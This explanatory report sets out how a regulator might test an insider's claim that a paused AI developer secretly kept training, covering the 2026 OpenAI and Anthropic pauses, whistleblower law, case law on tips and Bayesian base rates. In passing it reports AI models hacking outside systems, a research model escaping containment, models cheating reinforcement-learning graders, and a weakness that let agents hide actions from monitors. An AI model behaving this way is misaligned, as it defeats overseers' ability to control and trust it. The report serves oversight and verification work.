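# Corroborating or refuting an insider's claim that a paused AI developer kept training

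## What a training pause forbids, and what an insider might report

A training pause is an AI developer's commitment to stop some or all of the computing work that makes its models more capable, usually until the developer has fixed a safety or security problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both stopped parts of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Each company decided for itself what to stop, when to resume and how much to publish about the pause.

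Someone who works for a paused developer, or for one of its suppliers, may come to believe that the developer continued the forbidden training and report this to a regulator. This report uses "regulator" for whoever has to judge the claim, whether a public authority, a treaty body or an appointed auditor, and "allegation" for the claim itself. It cites OpenAI and Anthropic only as examples of how companies word their pauses. The same difficulties would arise with a developer that had fully kept its word.

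### Training, inference and the chip-hour

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Pretraining runs on thousands of chips at once, meaning AI accelerators such as data-centre GPUs. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

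More specialised training follows. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in software environments, such as a coding project or a simulated network. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. A model can learn to score well by cheating, which is a known weakness of the method. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies traced part of the summer's trouble to their reinforcement-learning environments. This explains why most of the year's pauses targeted this stage.

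A training pause usually permits inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. Evaluation, the testing of a model, is also inference. Reinforcement learning makes a pause harder to check because it involves a great deal of inference too. The model runs each time it attempts a task, and its weights change only afterwards. A person who sees chips generating text therefore cannot easily tell whether the results are being used to update the weights.

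Developers and cloud companies count all of this work in chip-hours, one chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips busy for a day make 24,000 chip-hours, whatever the chips were doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, names computing power as one of the most promising things for an outsider to verify, because it is physical, countable and concentrated in few hands. The report judges that outsiders could check the amount of computing, and its split between training and inference, today or in the near future, but it rates the methods for looking inside a model as inadequate for verification.

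### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI described its summer measures in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the latter named for its then-unreleased flagship model. The Tribune, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and other outlets reported OpenAI's 23 October statement on the September pause. Anthropic described its reinforcement-learning pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It disclosed the delay to its pretraining in October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, which Reuters covered in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, published by NDTV.

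| Pause | Dates | What stopped | What continued, or lay outside the wording | How it ended | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week halt | Two weeks, after the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Over by 18 August; some smaller experimental runs still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI |
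| OpenAI, largest run | Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Restarted under new security requirements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Eleven days, to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models; tests of the company's own containment | Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October | The Tribune |
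| Anthropic, reinforcement learning | "Several weeks", over by 31 August for most of the work | Higher-risk environments, for unreleased models | Environments that Anthropic did not class as higher-risk | Some environments still on hold on 31 August, awaiting manual review or a better monitor | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining | More than a month; press reports give no start or end date | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Everything else, as far as the press reports go | Restart date not public | NDTV |

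None of these is a pause in the everyday sense. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the summer measures with the far broader and longer pause that the campaign group PauseAI asks for.

The two-week halt covered "reinforcement learning (RL) training on our latest models intended for deployment", so it did not cover pretraining, RL on older models, or RL on models built purely for research. The OpenAI model that slipped its restrictions in September was an internal research model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the pause as "narrower than the word implies". That's fair, though OpenAI was open about the smaller runs that continued.

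By 1 September the company was describing the same two weeks differently. It said it had paused "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", without mentioning reinforcement learning or deployment. The August post described the big run that stayed on hold as "planned", which suggests it had not begun, but the September post describes OpenAI as restarting it, which suggests it had. This difference could determine whether a regulator treats a trial launch of that run in mid-August as a breach of the hold or as harmless preparation.

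Sources disagree about when OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI counted eleven days to 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September, the day TechSpot gives for the escape. But the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, reported that the company decided to halt only hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. Training on 22 September would break the pause if it began on the 20th, but not if it began on the 25th. Perhaps OpenAI stopped the affected work at once and the rest on the Friday. The wire copy in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is inconsistent with an eleven-day pause and looks like a typo for 20 September.

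Anthropic's reinforcement-learning pause applied to environments labelled "higher-risk", and Anthropic itself decided which ones qualified. An insider who saw a reinforcement-learning job running in August would need to know which environments it used to tell whether it broke the pause. The company's remark that "the majority of RL has resumed" suggests that the label had covered much of the work, but the company published no list of the labelled environments.

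An insider could even more easily mistake a freeze on code changes for a pause in training. In April, months before the incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it overhauled them. It did not say that training runs stopped, though its own post at one point calls the period "the pause". An employee who heard in April that reinforcement learning was frozen, and then saw a run in progress, could honestly report a breach that never happened.

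The pretraining delay differs from the others because the public learned of it only afterwards. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. So there was no public promise to break while the delay lasted. An allegation about those weeks would have to rest on an internal instruction, or on the accuracy of what the company later told investors.

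### The same observation under different pauses

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer reports a large reinforcement-learning job on an unreleased model in the third week of August. If the developer had adopted OpenAI's summer wording and dates, the two weeks would have ended by then, so the job would be allowed unless it was the largest planned run, which stayed on hold until the 28th. Under Anthropic's wording, the job could run all month on ordinary environments, but it would breach the pause as soon as somebody added one from the higher-risk group. If the developer had only postponed a pretraining run, the engineer's report would be accurate but would not show a breach.

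The engineer can infer even less from busy chips. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, in which other models inspect what a model is doing, adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors, and none of that extra computing trains a model. Smaller runs and evaluations also used chips throughout the summer halt.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The summary of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "high-compute red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find the holes). The agents needed a model running on chips, but OpenAI says internal inference on its frontier models resumed on 1 October, after tests that it presents as its justification for resuming. Either the pause had an exception for this work or the agents ran on models it didn't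 cover, and a technician looking at the load on the machines could not have told which.

### Who outside could have known

Outsiders had very little information. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's notice covered its release plan but not what it was running on its chips.

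On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems and the controls around them, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So even reviewers with inside access were relying on the company's word about the fixes. Their review covered the monitoring of agents, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone asked them to check whether training had stopped. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, which was to cover its incidents.

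The people best placed to know whether training continued worked inside the companies. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its safety decisions may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is the closest to an independent overseer in any of the five cases, but it belongs to the company's own foundation. Landlords, power suppliers and cloud companies hold records that could help show whether training continued, but they have no reason to compare them with the text of a pause.

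The companies have a reason to cut a pause short. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed market pressure among the factors that would decide how long such efforts last. The companies were also not held to account by a standing pledge. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models' abilities exceeded its control of them, but it rolled that commitment back in February. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic says it also wants a verifiable mechanism for coordination across the industry.

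### Where an insider can take the report

The UN advisers list four ways to verify what AI developers do: audits, software records, hardware that attests to its own use, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They add that self-reporting by companies does not replace outside checks. Several public bodies can take an insider's report, but none has a duty to check whether a company kept a pause it imposed on itself. The insider therefore has to allege something else, typically that the company made a false statement.

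In California, the relevant law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. As enacted, it bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for going to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Other staff, such as an accountant who noticed an odd invoice, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act does not mention pauses, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. A company that announced a halt on safety grounds and secretly kept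 training would plausibly violate this rule, though probably not if a gap in the wording of its announcement allowed the training.

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of such models, evaluate the models and impose fines. These powers exist to enforce the duties in the Act, which do not include keeping a voluntary pause.

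An insider at a developer that has sold shares to the public can also report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which accepts tips from anyone and can act on material misstatements to investors. Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on 19 November, and its prospectus describes the pretraining delay, so whether that delay happened as described is now a question of securities law as well as safety.

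Some arms-control treaties provide for challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a suspect site at short notice. The pauses of 2026 are not backed by any such right. In the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep a working means of switching off, slowing down or suspending their models, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As the report describes it, this requirement covers the ability to stop, not proof that a company has stopped.

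## Taking the report and turning it into claims that can be checked

Whichever body the insider goes to will start with one person's account, partly witnessed and partly heard from others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including how a developer works. They were writing about agreements between states, but a regulator dealing with a single company could use the same methods. The first few days matter a lot because a careless interview could spoil the account or a careless letter could expose the insider.

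### An invented case

A hypothetical developer can use 200,000 chips, some owned and some rented. All the numbers here are invented. The developer has announced a pause on all pretraining, including small runs. Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference may continue.

An engineer at the company tells the regulator that the developer ran pretraining day and night for 40 days during the pause, on 16,384 chips that it rents from a cloud provider and that are all in one hall. That comes to about 15.7 million chip-hours, a little over 8% of what all 200,000 chips could deliver in the same time. The engineer saw the job list on two nights and heard the rest from a colleague, who also said that the head of research had ordered the run.

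A job list is the live display of a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to computing jobs. It typically has one line per job, with the job's name, the account that submitted it, the number of servers it occupies and how long it has been running. It doesn't normally describe what the job computes.

### Taking the account

The regulator has to protect the engineer's identity before doing anything else, because nobody can take back a leaked name. It gives the report a case number, keeps the name in a separate file that only one or two officials can open, and talks to the engineer on devices and accounts that the employer doesn't control. It should also tell the engineer the limits of confidentiality at the start. The US statute on intelligence whistleblowers, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, offers a model. It bars the inspector general, who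 is the internal watchdog for the US intelligence agencies, from disclosing an employee's identity without consent. The exceptions are when the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable, and when the disclosure is to the Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute.

Details in the account can identify the engineer even after the name is removed. Suppose thirty people can open the job list and only four of them did so on both nights. Then anyone who reads that the source saw the list on those two nights has nearly identified the engineer. So the regulator needs two versions of the account, a complete one for the locked file and a working one that leaves out the two nights, the engineer's job and any mention of the colleague.

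The interviewer should then let the engineer tell the whole story before asking about any detail. A question like "So this was pretraining?" introduces a term the engineer may not have used, and afterwards nobody can tell whether it came from the job list, the colleague or the interviewer. It is safer to ask what the engineer saw, write down the answer in the engineer's own words, and date it. Under title 5 of the U.S. Code, an inspector general must help an intelligence employee put a complaint in writing, or make a written record of a spoken complaint if that isn't feasible. If the dated record shows that the engineer named a job, an account and a start time before the regulator had seen any logs, the regulator can test those details as predictions when the logs arrive.

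On the second pass, the interviewer goes through the story sentence by sentence and asks how the engineer knows each thing. For the job list, the useful questions are dull ones:

- Did the list give a number of chips, or a number of servers that the engineer multiplied? With eight chips to a server, 16,384 chips would appear as 2,048 servers.
- Was there a column for running time? If one line showed a job that had already run for nineteen days, a single glance would cover nineteen days.
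- Did the list name the hall, or only a cluster, which the engineer then took to be in that hall?

When the engineer is reporting something a colleague said, the interviewer should ask for the colleague's words, as closely as the engineer can remember them, and when the conversation took place. The colleague may have been repeating someone else without the engineer knowing. The interviewer should also ask what the engineer thinks the pause forbids, in case the engineer has confused the pause with something like Anthropic's code freeze in April.

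The interviewer should also ask who else has heard the story, because if the engineer told a journalist, a later newspaper article based on that account will not be a second source. Everyone who makes a report should be asked whether they have a quarrel with the company, a financial interest or contact with a competitor, so that the question does not sound like an accusation.

### Securing documents and preserving records

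The engineer may have a screenshot or an email. The regulator should keep the original untouched and work from a copy. It should log everyone who handles the file and record its hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A file can reveal who supplied it, since a screenshot may show the name of the logged-in user and some companies mark documents invisibly to trace leaks. Investigators outside the small intake team should therefore get a typed description, and the file should never go to the developer for comment.

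The regulator should not ask the engineer to go back and take a picture of the list. The scheduler may keep a record of who opened it, the engineer may break a law or a contract, and the regulator could later have to explain why it used an employee to collect evidence that it could have ordered the company to produce. Intelligence employees have some legal protection here, because a December 2024 amendment treats a disclosure of classified information to an inspector general as authorised, despite any nondisclosure agreement, if the employee follows the security rules. An engineer bound by a company's confidentiality agreement would need to find out which local law, if any, gives similar protection before handing anything over.

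Investigators don't hold most of the evidence, and companies routinely delete old logs to save storage. A preservation order requires a company to keep certain records, but not yet to hand them over. In the invented case, the developer, the cloud provider, the power supplier and the building's owner should each get one. The cloud provider keeps its own usage records and has less reason than the developer to lose them. A regulator without the legal power to issue an order can still send a letter asking a company to keep the same records, although ignoring a letter carries fewer consequences.

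The wording of the order can expose the engineer. If it covered only one hall's scheduler logs on two named nights, the developer would learn roughly what the engineer saw and when. A safer order covers every site and every supplier of computing, from a month before the pause until further notice. It includes types of record the engineer never had access to. It covers access logs only as part of a general request for all system logs, since a separate request would prompt the developer to check who had looked at the job list. If the regulator oversees several paused developers, it can send them all the same letter.

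An order this broad means keeping every log from 200,000 chips, which takes storage and staff time, and a company may object that such a vague order is a fishing expedition. If the order arrives the morning after the engineer and the colleague talked, the colleague will guess at once that the engineer reported the conversation. Waiting two weeks would make the connection less obvious, but the oldest logs might be deleted in the meantime. The regulator can ask in the first interview how long the company keeps its logs. If it keeps them only briefly, that would justify sending the order immediately.

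### How the law tests a tip

Police and courts have long had to decide how far to act on a report they can't yet confirm. In *Illinois v. Gates*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983, the report was an anonymous handwritten letter that reached the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, on 3 May 1978. The writer accused a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of living off drug sales. The writer said Sue would drive their car to Florida that day, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with over $100,000 worth of drugs in the trunk.

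A detective learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance arrive, go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates and drive north the next morning with an unidentified woman. A judge issued a search warrant based on the letter and these observations, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. The Illinois courts threw out the evidence under a two-part test. A tip had to both show how the informant knew and, separately, give reason to think that the informant was honest or the information reliable.

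The Supreme Court agreed that the letter was not enough by itself, but it abandoned the two-part test. It said a judge should weigh the informant's honesty, reliability and basis of knowledge together, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Even where an informant's motives are in doubt, a detailed description of wrongdoing that the informant saw first-hand deserves extra weight. That helps the engineer only with what the engineer saw in the job list on those two nights. An officer's sworn statement that a credible person had given him reliable information would still not justify a warrant, because it states only a conclusion and gives the judge nothing to assess.

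Justice Brennan, dissenting, wanted to keep some assurance that an honest or credible person had obtained the information in a reliable way. A regulator has reason to share his concern, because officials who weigh everything at once can fail to notice that the person telling a vivid story doesn't know the crucial part. The regulator could record separately whether the insider is honest and how they know what they claim, even if it then weighs the two together.

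The letter also wrongly said that Sue would fly home after leaving the car, when in fact she drove. Justice Stevens thought the error undermined the tip, but the majority replied that it had never required informants to be infallible. By the same reasoning, an error like 38 days instead of 40 shouldn't discredit the engineer's report.

#### Details that anyone could know

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young black male in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked a boy in a plaid shirt there and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller was right about the place and the clothes, but a passer-by could have described those without knowing about a gun. The Court said a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" as well as in identifying the person it accuses.

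Clothing did count in an older case, *Draper v. United States* (1959), which the majority in *Gates* called the classic example of corroboration. An informant told narcotics agents that a man named Draper would arrive in Denver by train from Chicago on one of two days, wearing a light-coloured raincoat, brown slacks and black shoes, walking fast and carrying heroin. The officers saw a man matching this description get off a train, and the court held that they had reasonable grounds to arrest him. But this informant had given accurate tips before and described an arrival that had not yet happened, whereas the caller in Miami had no known record and described a boy who was already standing in public.

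In the invented case, the cloud contract is like the plaid shirt. Suppose the regulator confirms that the provider has such a hall and that the developer rents 16,384 chips there. The provider's sales staff would know this, and so might a competitor that had bid for the same space. Confirming it shows that the regulator has the right hall, but is little evidence of what ran there. If the engineer gave a job's name and start time and the provider's log later matched them, that would be much better evidence, because few outsiders could have known them. These details would be closer to the travel plans in *Gates*, which the majority thought the informant had probably learned from the couple or from someone they trusted.

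The comparison with *Gates* is weaker on one point. Someone who knew the couple's travel plans in advance probably also knew about the drugs, but an engineer can know a job's name, size and start time and still be wrong about what it was doing. Access to the job list is therefore good evidence that the engineer isn't making things up, but weaker evidence that the job was pretraining.

The Supreme Court also judged the officers by what they knew before the frisk, so finding the gun could not justify it. A regulator should likewise write down its grounds for each step before taking it, so that it can show what it knew at the time if the developer challenges the order in court. The justices distinguished an anonymous caller from a known informant, who can be held responsible for a false report. The engineer should therefore give the regulator their name, and the regulator should keep it from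 the developer.

These rules govern police searches under the US constitution and don't bind a treaty body or a hired auditor. An authority that only asks for records also usually has to meet a lower standard than officers who want to search a car. The reasoning about which confirmed details should raise confidence is still useful here.

#### The 14-day test for intelligence whistleblowers

The procedure for US intelligence employees is closer to a regulator's situation, because an official receives an insider's confidential report and has to decide quickly whether to take it further. Under the U.S. Code, an employee who intends to tell Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, may first report it to an inspector general. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to determine whether the complaint "appears credible".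 The statute doesn't define that phrase, but the standard is evidently much lower than proof, since two weeks is too short for a full investigation.

An early version of the bill in the 105th Congress, covering the CIA's inspector general, allowed 60 days, but lawmakers settled on 14, counted from the day the complaint arrived. Since December 2024, the 14 days have started only when the employee confirms the intention to go to Congress, so a complaint could wait indefinitely if nobody asks for that confirmation. A regulator would do better to count from the day it has a written account, because companies keep deleting logs while it deliberates.

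The inspector general has to decide whether a complaint involves an "urgent concern" as the statute defines it, and whether it appears credible. In the case discussed in a 2019 Justice Department opinion, the inspector general had found both. Only the second question is about the evidence, and in 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide the first. A regulator looking into a voluntary pause should also keep these questions separate. The engineer may be believable and still describe something that no law forbids, in which case the regulator should say so and not call the report unfounded.

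When the inspector general finds a complaint credible, it goes to the head of the agency concerned, who has seven days to pass it on to the congressional intelligence committees. Copying this step would be a mistake, because it would mean sending the engineer's statement to the developer's chief executive. The rules for employees are worth borrowing, though. The inspector general must notify the employee within three days of each action on the complaint. An employee whose complaint the inspector general doesn't find credible can still take it to the committees, after giving notice and following security instructions. The ban on reprisals doesn't protect anyone who knew the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true, according to the text in PolicyRisk. The duty to notify needs the most adjustment. The regulator can tell the engineer that it has acted, but if it also shares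 what it has found, the engineer's later recollections will no longer be independent.

### Five claims from one account

"They kept training" is too broad to check. The engineer's account in the invented case contains at least five claims, and some could be true and others false. For each claim, the table lists a record that would show it and permitted activity that could look the same.

| Claim | How the engineer knows | Record that would show it | Permitted activity that could look the same |
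|---|---|---|---|
| **Site:** the chips were in one hall rented from the cloud provider | Saw a cluster name on the job list; heard from the colleague which hall it was | Rental contract; the provider's register of which servers it assigned to which customer | Another customer's work in the same hall; the developer's own inference there |
| **Dates:** the job ran day and night for 40 days within the pause | Saw the list on two nights; heard the rest | Start and stop times in the scheduler's log; the provider's usage records | A series of short permitted jobs; a rental that continued while the chips sat idle |
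| **Chip count:** 16,384 chips worked on one job | Saw it on the list | The scheduler's record of servers assigned to the job; the provider's usage records | Chips that a job had reserved but wasn't using; many small jobs under one name |
| **Kind of work:** the job was pretraining | Heard it from the colleague | The job's launch settings and code; logs of the data it read; saved copies of the weights | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, large-scale evaluation or inference; hardware tests |
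| **Who ordered it:** the head of research | Heard it from the colleague | The account that submitted the job; approval records; internal messages | Approval of a permitted job with a similar name; an automatic restart that nobody ordered |

The engineer has little direct knowledge of dates. Both sightings were at night, so even the "day and night" claim depends on the colleague. A developer might use the same chips to answer customers' requests during the day and switch them to other work after midnight, when there are fewer requests. The scheduler's log would quickly show whether this happened. The regulator also has to compare the log with the exact start of the pause, which is not always clear. OpenAI's September pause, for example, had two possible starting dates.

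Whether there was a breach depends mostly on what kind of work the chips were doing. The regulator could confirm the hall, the 40 days and all 16,384 chips, and the developer could still truthfully say it was running reinforcement learning. A job's name isn't conclusive either, because engineers name jobs for their own convenience. A job with "pretrain" in its name could be an evaluation of a model that had finished pretraining months earlier.

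The difficulty comes partly from how the developer worded its pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Under a rule like that, inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, but the amount of computing would matter more than the type of training. If a developer promises to stop only pretraining, the regulator has to tell apart two kinds of training that may run on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to classify computing work from outside measurements alone if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it, and easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. In the invented case, the code and launch settings belong to the developer, so the regulator will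 probably need the developer's records or a person who has seen them.

The claim about who gave the order matters less at this stage, because forbidden pretraining would breach the pause whether the head of research ordered it or a script restarted it by accident. Whether someone ordered it, and who, would affect any penalty, and would matter a great deal if the company were accused of knowingly lying.

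Three of the five claims depend wholly or largely on the colleague, including the one that determines whether there was a breach. The regulator can't simply call the colleague, because if the colleague told only the engineer, a call would reveal that the engineer had gone to the regulator.

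## How likely a single report is to be true, mistaken or planted

The regulator can't safely call the colleague yet, so it has to decide how far to trust the engineer's account by itself. Assigning even a rough probability helps, because it requires the regulator to estimate how often reports like this turn out to be true and, separately, how much this one differs from the rest.

### Updating by odds

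Before the regulator knows anything about a particular report, its starting estimate is the base rate, the share of comparable reports that turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the regulator converts the base rate to odds, the chance that the allegation is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

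odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the invented case the base rate is 5%, so the odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The engineer's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose there are 1,000 reports about paused developers, of which 50 are true and 950 are false, and that 40 of the true reports and 190 of the false ones each come from a named employee who has seen a job list. That is 80% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, which gives the ratio of 4. The regulator has one of these 230 reports, of which 40, or about 17%, are true.

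The figure is lower than many people would guess for an honest-sounding engineer because the calculation starts with false reports nineteen times as common as true ones, and a ratio of 4 only partly offsets that. The table shows how the figure changes with other starting points.

| Base rate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
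| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

The same account from the same engineer has a 4% chance of being true if the base rate is 1%, and a 50% chance if it is 20%. A regulator that can't defend one base rate should use a range and check whether its next step would change anywhere within it. It should write the range down before reading the report, because a vivid story may tempt it to raise the base rate afterwards. It should also count each feature of the report only once. If the base rate comes from reports by named employees, the fact that the engineer is named can't also raise the likelihood ratio.

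A competitor's accusation can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer is breaking its pause before anyone has complained, and that a rival would accuse it whether or not it was cheating, because the rival gains if the pause lasts longer. The accusation then leaves the probability at 5%. A rival that had heard something might be slightly more likely to complain. If it would complain in 90% of the cases where training went on and 80% of the cases where it didn't, the ratio would be 1.125 and the probability would rise to 5.6%. Details that few outsiders could know are separate evidence and would still count if the logs confirmed them.

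Suppose that 150 of the 190 false reports in the invented example are honest mistakes and 40 are lies. Ruling out every lie would raise the probability that a report is true from 17% to 21%. Asking a question that exposed half of the honest mistakes, and that every true report passed, would raise it to 26%. These proportions are made up, but a regulator that expects more mistakes than lies should spend its first hours on how the engineer could be wrong.

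### Where a base rate might come from

No track record exists for reports about AI pauses, so a regulator will look to other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward programme for insiders. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips received and awards to 48 people in that fiscal year.

Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives about 0.2%, which isn't the share of tips that were true. The awards are mostly for information from earlier years, since an investigation has to finish first. They also require a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, so a true tip about a small fraud earns no award. The SEC refuses awards for other reasons that don't show whether the tip was true, such as when its staff already had the information or never used it. The count of 48 is also slightly too high, because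 it includes someone twice if they receive awards in two separate orders.

The 27,000 is also a poor denominator, because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips cuts the total to about 15,000 and raises the ratio to 0.3%, without making any tip more truthful. A regulator that wants to build its own base rate should therefore count separate allegations and record how many people made each one.

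Workplace hotlines have much higher substantiation rates. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to employers, analysed 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations for its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations it closed in 2025. The median was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones.

The regulator shouldn't use 44% as its base rate, which would raise the result from 17% to 76% at the same ratio of 4, because NAVEX counts a report as substantiated even if only part of it proved correct, and leaves out cases closed for insufficient information. If an employer received 100 allegations, confirmed 22, rejected 28 and couldn't resolve the other 50, its rate by this method would be 44%, although it had confirmed only 22% of the allegations. For claims about secret training runs, the unresolved share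 could be large.

The rates also vary widely with the subject. Employers confirmed 79% of insider-trading reports and 16% of complaints about retaliation. The rate for accounting matters fell from 61% to 46% in one year. Rates for the middle 80% of organisations ranged from 8% to 83%. Most of the reports concern subjects such as pay or rudeness at work, which a manager can often settle by talking to a few people.

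The gap between named and anonymous reports suggests that named reports are more likely to be true, but it doesn't show that anonymous reporters lie more often. An investigator can call a named person with further questions, whereas the median organisation heard again from only 31% of its anonymous reporters. Some true anonymous reports probably went unconfirmed because nobody could answer the investigator's questions.

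Fraud surveys can also mislead because they cover only actual frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studied 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries. Its press release, reprinted as Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), states that 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) adds that 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. The regulator needs to know how often tips turn out to be true, which these figures can't show because the sample leaves out tips about frauds that never happened.

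On this evidence, a regulator's base rate for true reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to several tens of percent. A low figure makes sense for AI pauses because the pauses of 2026 were narrow and permitted work can look like forbidden work, so honest mistakes should be common. But a named employee at a frontier developer risks a well-paid career by reporting, which should deter people who have only a vague suspicion. The invented 5% gives more weight to the likelihood of honest mistakes, and a regulator could reasonably choose a higher figure.

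### Four ways a report can be wrong

**An honest mistake** is probably the most common error, and the regulator can test for it by checking where each piece of the account came from. It already has the engineer's answers about what came from the job list and what came from the colleague. It can now ask, "If the job had been reinforcement learning, what would you have seen that was different?" If the engineer answers that the line on the job list would have looked the same, the sighting has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the kind of work, though it may still be good evidence for the number of chips. If the engineer instead mentions something specific, such as the absence of the many small jobs that normally run a model's practice tasks, that would raise the ratio.

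An employee with a grudge over a lost promotion or job may want to hurt the company. The test is whether the account has details that only an insider could know, and whether the insider told anyone before the quarrel began. A dated message to a friend in the second week of the pause is hard to explain by a dismissal in the sixth. Insider details don't rule out a lie, because an angry engineer inventing a breach would probably pick a real job, with its real name and start time, and lie about what it was doing. Matching details would then confirm that the job ran, but not what it was doing.

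Anger can lead an insider to invent a breach, or to report a real one they would otherwise have kept quiet about. Learning of a grudge should therefore lower the ratio only if grudges are more common behind false reports than behind true ones, and the size of the reduction is a guess. The insider may also be angry because the company ignored the warning they are now repeating.

To judge whether a source has a financial motive, the regulator should ask who gains from the report and what has to happen before they do. An SEC award pays 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the informant gains only if the case succeeds. A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back after the price has fallen. Short sellers need only bad publicity and can take the profit before anyone checks the claim. If a financial motive seems possible, the regulator can ask the securities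 authority whether anyone connected to the source placed unusual trades just before the report. It can also keep the report quiet while it checks, which does little harm to an honest insider but denies a short seller the publicity.

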